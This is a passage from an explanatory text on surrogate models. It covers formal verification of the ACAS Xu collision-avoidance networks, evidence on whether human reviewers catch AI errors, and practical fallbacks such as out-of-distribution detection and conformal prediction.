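An exact count of the violations was still unfinished after 24 hours, so the study used an approximate method. The method repeatedly splits the region in two, with each split meant to put half of the known violations on each side, and keeps one side at random. Once the remaining piece is small enough, it counts the violations there exactly and scales up the result to estimate the total. Repeating this 350 times gives lower and upper bounds that hold with at least 99% confidence. For one network, violations fill between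 2.35% and 5.22% of the region.

Random testing can find a violation that common without a formal proof. The chance that 300 random inputs from the region would all miss it is less than 1 in 1,000. Proofs are more useful for ruling out rare failures. The percentage isn't the probability of a violation in flight, because real encounters aren't spread evenly over the region.

Not every violation is dangerous. Katz and colleagues judged this violation acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory and may continue a turn when the intruder is far away. Continuing the turn wastes time and fuel but does not necessarily bring the aircraft closer together.

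### Safety over a whole encounter

A network can satisfy every property of this kind and still allow a collision. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at 800 feet per second each, and the network correctly advises one of them to make a strong turn, but only once they are 3,200 feet apart. They will meet in two seconds. By then the turn will have changed that aircraft's heading by 6 degrees and moved it about 80 feet sideways, far short of the 500 feet needed. Each advisory also affects the next one, so safety depends on the whole sequence and on how the aircraft responds. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that no one had yet proved that the 45 networks would prevent every collision.

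Julian and Kochenderfer obtained such proofs for two simplified open-source systems, HorizontalCAS, which gives turn advisories, and VerticalCAS, which gives climb and descent advisories. They calculated a set of situations guaranteed to include every one that could follow from each starting point, and showed that none was a near-collision. They could also allow for slow pilots and inaccurate sensors. The VerticalCAS networks matched their table's advisory only 94.9% of the time, so a surrogate can be provably safe without being a close copy. But the proofs assume limits on how sharply the aircraft turn or accelerate, and HorizontalCAS was tested at only one speed for each aircraft.

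Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the 45 prototypes over their full range of speeds by working backwards from collisions:

1. List every situation in which the aircraft have come too close, and divide these into small cells. The first attempt had 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
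3. Round those earlier positions, speeds and headings to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep only the situations in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the cell.
4. Repeat until no earlier situation remains, which means the cell is unreachable, or until the aircraft are so far apart that the encounter has not yet begun. The second outcome is a path to a collision.
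5. Replay that path with the original networks, without rounding, to check that the collision still happens.

The assumptions favoured the networks. Sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. Even so, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder was catching up from behind, and the unmanned aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks' advisories turned it back into danger.

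Random testing would probably have missed some of these failures. In 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions. When the altitude difference was changing, they found an average of 0.07. In 150 million encounters with a changing altitude difference, every collision involved an unmanned aircraft flying at 343 feet per second or less, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

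These collisions are consistent with the favourable simulations, because a system can reduce the average number of near-collisions and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened. The two studies also tested different networks.

Bak and Tran did prove that one version of the system, which rounds its inputs before running the networks, is safe when the unmanned aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The networks are meant to work at speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, so it would need to be extended to cover the moments in between.

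### Whether the table is to blame

Bak and Tran report results only for the networks, so the collisions they found could have come from the table or been introduced by the networks. Running the table through the same encounters would help distinguish these two sources.

The networks could plausibly have inherited unsafe advice from their table, because a related table contained some. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues examined ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, which tells pilots to climb or descend. They proved which advisories would keep two aircraft apart if both otherwise flew straight, then checked the table against these results at 649 billion points. At 2.3% to 2.4% of the points, the table's advisory could lead to a near-collision although a safer one was available.

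Some of the advisories created a danger. In one example, a climbing aircraft would have passed safely through the intruder's altitude, but the table advised it not to climb. It levelled off and met the intruder about 20 seconds later. The designers traced much of the problem to poor timing estimates and began to improve them.

The 2.3% figure overstates the danger because the analysis assumes the pilot follows the first advisory for the rest of the encounter, while the real system can issue a corrected advisory a few seconds later. The figure also describes an earlier version of a different table, so it doesn't show how many errors the ACAS Xu table contains.

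### Keeping part of the table

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed a hybrid that uses the networks where they match the table and keeps the table as a fallback elsewhere. Most of the work happens before the aircraft takes off:

1. Divide the inputs into boxes whose corners are entries in the table.
2. For each box, use formal verification to check that every advisory the networks could give inside it is one that the table allows there. A quick approximate method settles most boxes, and slower exact ones, including Reluplex, handle the rest.
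3. Store the part of the table that covers the boxes that fail.
4. In flight, check whether the current situation falls in a stored box. If it does, use the table, and otherwise use the networks.

Christensen and colleagues report the memory that two versions of this design need:

| Network shape | Agreement with the table | Networks | Stored part of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of equal width | 95.4% | 122 MB | 162 kB |
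| Layers that get narrower | 95.8% | 218 MB | 39 kB |

Both versions would fit in 512 MB, but their networks are far larger than the 45 prototypes, so the 3 MB figure doesn't apply to the hybrid. The stored part of the table would also grow in a complete system. Damour's team tested only aircraft at the same altitude, with one fixed speed for each, which gave 304,000 boxes. Covering all speeds would take about 37 billion boxes. The team chose those speeds because they usually represent the worst case, but this gives weaker assurance than checking the other speeds too.

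Christensen's group built open-source hybrids for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They checked every point in the table, rather than boxes, and stored the correct advisory wherever a network got it wrong. They trained and tested the networks on the same data. This is reasonable here because the table contains every point the networks have to reproduce, though it would normally be a serious mistake. In the best designs, the networks were right on at least 97% of points. The hybrids were almost 1,000 times smaller than the table for HorizontalCAS and more than 10 times smaller for VerticalCAS.

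Christensen and colleagues call the output 100% correct, but this means only that it matches the table at the stored points. The hybrid therefore has perfect fidelity at those points and reproduces every error in the table there. Between the points, the networks could still give different advice. Rounding each input to the nearest point, as Bak and Tran did, would prevent this.

The smallest hybrids also lose some information, because Christensen's group got better compression by training the networks to pick the best advisory without reproducing the scores. ACAS Xu allows for uncertain sensor readings by averaging the scores over several possible positions of the intruder. A network that gives only the best advisory can't support that calculation, so a developer would have to find another way to handle sensor error.

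A hybrid also loses most of the benefit of a network that outperforms its table. Julian's network had fewer near-collisions partly because it departed from the table, and the hybrid is designed to remove such departures. The guarantee may be worth this loss, but errors in the table then matter more.

### What aviation regulators require

Every network in this case is a research prototype or part of a simplified system. Before putting one in service, a manufacturer would have to persuade regulators that it is safe. The established standards, which require engineers to set out requirements and show that the software meets each one, were not written for networks that learn their behaviour from data. Developers have shown that they can use the conventional process for some machine-learning systems up to level C, the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality. More critical systems need additional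 methods.

Christensen and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration had both issued initial guidance. EASA's published concept paper, Issue 02, adds steps for managing data, training a model and verifying what it has learned. It calls for evidence that the model behaves reliably across its whole domain of validity, including rare cases, and statistical testing alone is not enough. A proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance from machine learning to AI in general, was still open for consultation. AS6983, an industry standard for machine learning in aviation, had not yet been published.

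The hybrid suits this approach because the table is a precise specification. An engineer can show that the system meets it by checking every box or point, which is impossible for a network that recognises runways in photographs. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) makes this argument for ACAS Xu, based on the draft of the industry standard. A manufacturer using this argument would still need to show separately that the table gives safe advice, and to check its case against the final versions of Issue 03 and AS6983.

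## Arguments for human oversight, and whether people catch the errors

Engineers can check a collision avoidance network against the lookup table it approximates before it flies. Hospitals and courts seldom have such a complete specification, so they often rely on a person to catch a surrogate's mistakes. That person might review every case, review only some, or have the authority to switch the system off, and each arrangement needs its own justification.

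### Four arguments for keeping a person in charge

A surrogate gives an answer for any input and may give no sign when the input is outside its domain of validity. All the forecasts from the weather emulator trained without strong storms wrongly showed Hurricane Lee weakening at first. This risk justifies human oversight only if a person is more likely to notice an error than the surrogate is to signal one. Even then, a person need not review every case, because a program can compare each input with the data used to fit the surrogate and flag unusual ones for review. The program can also miss problems, so someone should check a random sample of the unflagged cases and be able to stop the system if the sample contains serious errors.

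People also have information that the model doesn't receive. A doctor can see that a patient is confused and sweating when the model receives only age and blood pressure, and a judge knows how serious the current charge is, which COMPAS doesn't use. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, explains that fixed rules make the decisions of officials such as judges and social workers consistent, but discretion lets these officials respond to circumstances that the rule-makers didn't foresee.

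The argument assumes that the extra facts bear on the decision and that the person weighs them well. It comes closest to justifying review of every case, because nobody knows which patients have an important unrecorded fact until someone checks. Running the original model again wouldn't help, since it lacks the same fact. But if the same fact matters in many cases, adding it to the model's inputs may work better than relying on every reviewer to remember it.

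Someone must also answer for a decision and hear appeals. When Glenn Rodríguez found an error on his COMPAS form, he needed a person who could check whether it had changed his score and, if it had, reconsider the decision. This argument rests on the moral premises that institutions owe people reasons for decisions that seriously affect them and must be able to correct mistakes. The person hearing the appeal doesn't have to be more accurate than the surrogate on average. The argument supports reviewing contested cases and naming an official responsible for the whole system. It also requires telling people about the decision, because, as Green notes, those affected by automated decisions often receive no notice. It doesn't support requiring an official to sign off on every case, because a routine signature doesn't give anyone a hearing.

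Finally, some harm is irreversible. If a surgeon removes an organ by mistake, no later correction will restore it. Human review is worthwhile when the harm would be permanent, the delay does little damage and the reviewer catches enough errors. This argument supports reviewing only irreversible decisions, and it fails when delay is itself dangerous, as when two aircraft are two seconds from colliding.

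All four arguments support giving someone the authority to stop the system. A surrogate tends to repeat its mistakes on similar cases, so a person who notices the same error in ten cases can stop the system before it repeats that error in the next thousand.

### What a reviewer has to achieve

Apart from the argument about appeals, these arguments depend on reviewers improving the decisions. A reviewer can repair a wrong answer but can also spoil a right one. Suppose the surrogate is wrong in a fraction $e$ of cases, and the reviewer repairs a fraction $d$ of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction $w$ of the right ones. Review then improves accuracy only if

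$$e\,d > (1-e)\,w$$

For example, a surrogate might be wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients. A reviewer who corrects 60% of these errors fixes 30 answers. If the reviewer also overrules 4% of the 950 right answers, that adds 38 errors, and accuracy falls from 95% to 94.2%. Accuracy is higher if the reviewer sees only 100 patients who account for 30 of the errors. At the same rates, the reviewer then fixes 18 answers and adds about 3 errors, which raises accuracy from 95% to 96.5%.

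This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If missing a tumour does ten times as much harm as ordering a needless scan, a reviewer who catches tumours could do more good than harm even if they lowered overall accuracy.

### Combinations of people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on whether people and AI decide better together, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

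People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The result depended heavily on which was better. When people were better, the combination scored 0.46 higher than people alone, and when the AI was better, it scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone.

Two tasks from one study show the difference. The design and the AI's accuracy were the same in both:

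| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, people introduced four more errors into the AI's answers than they corrected. On the bird task, they corrected 17 more errors than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

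Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern for generative AI. AI agents carried out their analysis, which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, and will keep updating it. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors, but the two analyses agree closely despite sharing almost no studies.

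What an institution should conclude from this depends on whether a person must make the decision. If a doctor must decide anyway, the relevant comparison is with the doctor alone, and AI usually helps. If the hospital could let the AI decide, adding a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI will often make the decisions worse.

### Whether readable models and explanations help

Rudin's case for readable models depends on people noticing what a model leaves out when they can see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. They all saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which had either two inputs or eight.

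Most of the apartments were ordinary, but one had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for how unusual this combination was, so its prediction was far too high. People who had seen the formula corrected this prediction less than people who had not. On ordinary apartments, seeing a formula with two inputs made people better at guessing what the model would predict. It did not make them more inclined to follow the model's predictions, although doing so would have improved their estimates.

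For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model gave more accurate estimates than people with one. This supports the claim that a person can spot an unusual case that a model handles badly, but it also suggests that seeing the model's answer weakens this ability.

The formula was the model itself, so better fidelity would not have prevented the failure. However, the participants were members of the public recruited online, and an experienced estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms.

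Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each had a chance to correct the other. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they reached 89% when the AI showed its confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the words behind its answer. People and AI together were more accurate than either alone on all three tasks, which is good evidence that a human reviewer can improve accuracy when the two are about equally accurate.

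Explanations brought no significant benefit over showing only the AI's confidence. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by a human expert did no better. On the book reviews, though, explaining the top answer improved decisions by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, which may have taught them to be sceptical.

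AutoAnalysis found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, while the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. The newer finding is compatible with Bansal's because, if an AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept its answers more often will raise their average score, even if they also miss more of its errors. An institution that wants reviewers to catch errors therefore has to measure their performance on cases the AI got wrong.

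A surrogate explanation brings a further risk, because it can misdescribe the original model and still persuade the reader.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

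| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the two columns overstates the harm from wrong advice, since correct advice probably raised the scores in the first column. The 30% error rate was also artificial, and a radiologist who sees one wrong suggestion a month might be less alert than one who sees several in an hour.

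Wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, whose accuracy fell significantly below their unaided level when the AI was wrong. The review also reports that junior staff are more likely to agree with wrong advice, and that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to check.

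*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased output greatly reduced the benefit. Choosing reviewers is therefore difficult, because the doctors who gain most from the advice are often the least able to tell when it is wrong.

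Some results are more favourable. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model. They found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. In one, AMIE described a feature of a heart scan that the scan report did not explicitly mention. The cardiologists usually caught such errors, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall when they used AMIE. The 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out fabrications they missed.

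The cardiologists could check a claim about a scan report by reading the report, but the radiologists had no equally simple way to check a mammogram rating, because the rating is itself a matter of judgement. Oversight is more likely to work if reviewers can check the output against something other than their own impression.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who relies on AI every day may gradually become worse at working without it. The evidence so far comes mainly from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who began using such a system. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before the system was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in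 the patients.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that was planned in advance. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
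|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and found that neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from its results at the start.

The trial is evidence against a large loss of skill, but it can't exclude a moderate one. For all 13 doctors together, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The inexperienced doctors also had well over a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. Most of the doctors used the AI for only about 100 procedures, while a hospital might use it for years.

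AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. But only six doctors took part, so differences in individual talent could explain the result.

Together, these studies don't establish that reliance on AI generally erodes skill. The possibility still matters for oversight, because a reviewer needs unaided skill most when the AI fails. A hospital can check whether its reviewers are losing skill by having them handle some cases without the AI and tracking how well they do.

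### Policies that assume people can oversee algorithms

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 laws or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions "based solely on automated processing", and others require "meaningful human review". Few cite evidence that people can provide this oversight. Green concludes from experiments on people working with algorithms that people cannot oversee them reliably.

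If that is right, such policies can do harm as well as fail to help. An agency can defend an inaccurate or biased tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When the tool fails, its vendor and the agency's managers can blame a junior official who had little chance of catching the error.

Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, rather than let the algorithm decide alone. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. An agency should not use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates basic rights, even with a person checking its decisions.

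This criticism applies to people judging an algorithm's output case by case. It doesn't weaken the argument for giving people authority to stop a system, and Green's proposal would strengthen that authority by applying it before the system starts. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms reliably is also too general. The cardiologists caught most of AMIE's serious errors, and Bansal's participants improved on an AI that was about as good as they were. But evidence is still needed, because results vary so much between tasks that nobody can safely assume oversight will work.

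### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

Oversight is hardest to justify on grounds of accuracy when the AI is much better than the person checking it. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that simulates a panel of clinical experts. According to the Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system first decides what to ask about the patient's history and which findings from the physical examination matter. It then orders tests, and orders more if the results call for it, revising its list of possible diagnoses as it goes.

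EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

Suppose one of these physicians reviewed MAI-DxO's diagnoses on the hard cases, and that their errors were unrelated to the system's. In every 100 cases, the physician would be right and the system wrong about 6 times, and the system would be right and the physician wrong about 53 times. If the physician could always tell which diagnosis was right, the review would raise accuracy from 83% to 89%, but if they always chose their own, it would lower accuracy to 36%. Even 89% is probably too optimistic, because cases that are hard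 for the system are often hard for doctors too.

Doctors may also fail to benefit from an AI that outperforms them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six written cases each. Those who could use a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians may have lacked skill in prompting the model, in which case training could help.

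MAI-DxO's large lead over doctors doesn't show that hospitals can do without them. The comparison left out the specialist teams who would normally handle such cases. The cases were simulated, so doctors had no patient to look at, and the results could not show whether patients would have fared better. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with those of doctors. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports that in similar research, an older model, OpenAI's o1, outperformed physicians on diagnostic tasks that included real emergency department cases.

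These results are for whole systems, not surrogates. MAI-DxO runs on full-sized language models, and its developers did not build it as a cheaper imitation of another diagnostic system. If a hospital trained a small student model on MAI-DxO's diagnoses, the 83% figure would not apply to the student. The student might match most of the answers but give much worse reasons for them, as happened in the medical audit of distilled models. The hospital would have to test the student separately, and a doctor who has little to add to MAI-DxO might still catch many of the student's errors.

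The best check on a surrogate may therefore be the original model rather than a person. But the original shares any errors the surrogate inherited from it, so a person adds most by looking for those errors and for facts that neither model was given.

### What makes oversight work better

Defenders of human oversight can reply that many of these experiments gave reviewers a badly designed task. In most of the experiments, reviewers saw the AI's complete answer and then accepted or changed it. Several revisions to the task might help, though the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

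Reviewers do better with evidence that doesn't come from the surrogate, including their own first judgement. In one of Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments, people estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model. Those who then saw its formula corrected its large errors better than similar participants in the two earlier experiments. In another experiment, a note telling people that an apartment was unusual almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula. The note depended on the researchers knowing which apartments were unusual, so a hospital would need its own way of recognising unusual cases.

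Dividing the work between people and AI may also help. In AutoAnalysis, combinations of the two did better when each handled different parts of a task, but other differences between the studies may explain the improvement. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

The case for giving reviewers more time is less direct, because none of the experiments described here varied how long reviewers had. If people defer more when an answer is hard to check, then more time and access to the underlying records should make them defer less.

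Reviewers must be able to overrule a model to correct its errors, but having that power doesn't ensure they will. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, yet on average the systems performed worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

### Disagreements about facts and about responsibility

Whether reviewers catch errors, are misled by explanations or lose their skills over time depends on the task and the people, so an institution can't rely on an average from other settings. It can measure its own reviewers by mixing cases with known errors into their ordinary work and counting how many they catch.

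Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. Suppose a benefits agency's model makes fewer mistakes than its officials. One person may want the model to decide because fewer claimants would lose money wrongly. Another may think a claimant is owed a hearing from an official who can consider the whole situation, even if the decisions are less accurate. More experiments could measure the loss of accuracy, but the two people would still have to judge whether a hearing is worth that loss.

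A hospital may want to hold a doctor responsible for approving a system's wrong diagnosis, but whether that is fair depends partly on whether the doctor had a realistic chance of noticing the error. If very experienced radiologists usually go wrong when the system's suggestion is wrong, blaming one of them is hard to defend. More of the responsibility then lies with whoever chose the system and decided how people would check it.

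## Setting limits, fallbacks and human review for a surrogate in use

Before a surrogate handles its first real case, the people responsible for it have to decide which cases it may handle, what happens to the others and who can switch it off. They can work in this order:

1. Write down the domain of validity.
2. Choose how to detect inputs outside it.
3. Assign a fallback to each kind of alarm.
4. Arrange to rerun the original on a random sample of live cases.
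5. Direct human review to the cases most likely to be wrong.
6. Fix the results that will withdraw the surrogate.

### Writing down the domain of validity

A domain-of-validity statement gives the range of each input, the kinds of case the builder tested, the version of the original model and the decisions the surrogate may inform. For a hypothetical surrogate that predicts disability after a stroke, the statement might cover adults aged 40 to 90 whom doctors examined within 48 hours, at hospitals like those that supplied the test cases. It might allow staff to use the predictions to plan rehabilitation but not to withhold treatment.

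Ranges alone work badly when there are many inputs. Suppose a builder sets 25 ranges that each include 99% of patients. If the inputs are independent, about 22% of patients ($1 - 0.99^{25}$) will set off an alarm, most of them for one mildly unusual value. Ranges also let through strange combinations of ordinary values. They are best kept wide, to exclude impossible values and values outside the surrogate's training data.

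The original model also has a domain of validity. If a builder queries it about patients unlike any in its training data, the surrogate will learn to reproduce its unreliable predictions. The statement should record the limits of both models, because the original is a poor fallback for cases outside its own domain.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A program can measure how far a new input lies from the data used to fit the surrogate. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for correlations:

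$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ lists the average of each input, and $\Sigma$ records how much the inputs vary and how they vary together. Suppose weight and waist size have a correlation of 0.9. A patient who is two standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 2.1. A patient who is two above on weight but two below on waist size has a distance of 8.9, although each value is unremarkable by itself. The second patient's record may contain a typing error.

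This distance assumes that the data form a single cluster. If they form several, the distance to the nearest few training cases works better. Neither distance is much use on raw pixels, so for images, builders usually measure distances between a network's internal representations.

Another method is to fit several surrogates with different random starting points and flag the cases on which they disagree. For $M$ surrogates $g_1, \dots, g_M$ with average output $\bar g$,

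$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(g_m - f)^2 \;=\; (\bar g - f)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(g_m - \bar g)^2$$

The left side is the surrogates' average squared error in matching the original, $f$. Disagreement among the surrogates measures only the last term. If five surrogates put a patient's risk at 18%, 19%, 20%, 21% and 22% and the original puts it at 45%, the last term is 2 and the squared error they share is 625. Surrogates fitted to the same data tend to share its gaps, which is how all 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee could wrongly show it weakening. Agreement among surrogates is therefore only weak evidence of safety, although disagreement is still a useful warning.

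### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a range around each of the surrogate's outputs and guarantees how often the range will contain the right value, on average. It works with any surrogate:

1. Set aside $n$ calibration cases that played no part in fitting the surrogate.
2. Run both models on them and record each difference, $s_i = |f(x_i) - g(x_i)|$.
3. Sort the differences and find the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerable share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $\hat q$.
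4. For a new case, report the range $g(x) \pm \hat q$.

With 999 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 950. If the 950th smallest difference is 6 percentage points, a surrogate output of 53% becomes a range of 47% to 59%.

The guarantee is

$$P\big(\,|f(x_{\text{new}}) - g(x_{\text{new}})| \le \hat q\,\big) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the new case and the calibration cases is equally likely. The new difference is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. With 999 calibration cases, it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 950 of the 1,000 differences. This holds however bad the surrogate is, but a bad surrogate gets a wide range.

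These ranges cover only created error. A builder with recorded outcomes can use them in place of $f$, so that the ranges also cover inherited error. Yes-or-no outcomes need a different version of the method, which gives a set of possible answers.

The guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets. With only 99 calibration cases, the share of ranges that contain the original's output could easily be from about 90% to 98%.

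In this simple form, every case gets a range of the same width, so the width doesn't show whether an input is unfamiliar. Builders can fix this by dividing each difference by a measure of the case's difficulty, such as the disagreement among several surrogates, and multiplying $\hat q$ by the same measure for the new case. They can also apply the ranking to distances. If a program flags an input only when its distance would rank among the largest 1% of the calibration distances, it will flag at most about 1% of familiar cases, but there is no guarantee of how many unfamiliar ones it will catch.

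### How the guarantee fails

Suppose a hospital uses a surrogate whose ranges contain the original model's output for 97% of patients under 80 and 77% of older patients. If a tenth of the patients are older, the overall figure is the promised 95%. At a second hospital using the same surrogate, where half the patients are older, it falls to 87%. Staff there would see no sign of the drop, because the surrogate and its ranges look the same at both hospitals.

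If the mix of patients has changed in a known way, the builder can give more weight to calibration cases from the kinds of patient that have become more common. Reweighting can't help with kinds of patient absent from the calibration data, and the ranges for those patients might never contain the right value.

Even at the first hospital, the 95% ranges covered fewer than 95% of older patients. Calibrating each group separately corrects this if each group has enough cases. A 95% range needs at least 19 cases per group, though a few hundred give a steadier result.

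Filtering can also break the guarantee, because when a program sends unfamiliar cases elsewhere, the remaining cases no longer match the full calibration set. The builder should set the filter first, then calibrate only on cases that pass it.

### Choosing a fallback for each alarm

| Alarm | Fallback | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input is unfamiliar to the surrogate but within the original's domain | Original | It is likely to be more reliable there |
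| Input is outside the original's domain too | Person with access to the full record | Both models would be guessing |
| Surrogates disagree, or the conformal range crosses the threshold for a decision | Original | A small created error could change the decision |
| Value is missing or impossible | Person who can correct the record | Any model would work from a false input |
| The proper fallback can't answer in time | Cautious default | Waiting may do more harm |

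In the example with a range of 47% to 59%, a hospital that treats patients above 50% would run the original model because the range includes that threshold. It would not need to run the original for a surrogate output of 80% with the same margin.

A cautious default is an action chosen in advance because it does little harm if unnecessary, such as keeping a patient under observation. Some systems have no such action. In a collision avoidance system, for example, an unnecessary turn can create danger, which is one reason the hybrid design keeps part of the original table on board.

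Fallbacks also need enough capacity. If the original model takes two minutes per case and 500 cases a day set off an alarm, one computer needs about 17 hours to process them. If an epidemic raised the number to 2,000 a day, each day's cases would take about 67 hours. The plan should state which cases go first and what happens to the rest.

### Rerunning the original on live cases

Alarms can miss errors, so the institution also needs to check a random sample of all live cases. Suppose a group of hospitals uses a surrogate to sort 10,000 scans a day into urgent and routine, and reruns the original model on 100 of them, chosen at random. If the models normally disagree on 2% of scans, a month's 3,000 reruns are enough to estimate that rate to within about half a percentage point. One day's sample is too small to show much, since it has a 13% chance of containing no disagreements.

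The sample should include extra cases from small groups, for which the rule of three would otherwise give only a loose limit. The hospitals also need to keep a fixed copy of the original model, because if a supplier updates the model without notice, a rise in disagreements could come from the new version rather than from the surrogate or the patients.

Rerunning the sampled cases on the original model can't reveal errors the surrogate inherited from it, so experts also have to establish the right answer for some of those cases, or the hospitals have to wait for the patients' outcomes.

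Independent sampling can also reduce how much a decision depends on the model. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on drugs, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), grades a model's risk by its influence on the decision and by the harm a wrong decision could do. In one example, a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect, so the risk is high. In another, an AI system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug, and the manufacturer separately measures a sample from each batch. A wrong volume could do serious harm, but the separate check lowers the risk to medium.

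That reasoning applies better to vials than to patients' scans, because a manufacturer can hold back a batch until it has measured the sample, whereas a hospital that checks a sample of yesterday's scans has already acted on them.

### Where reviewers should spend their time

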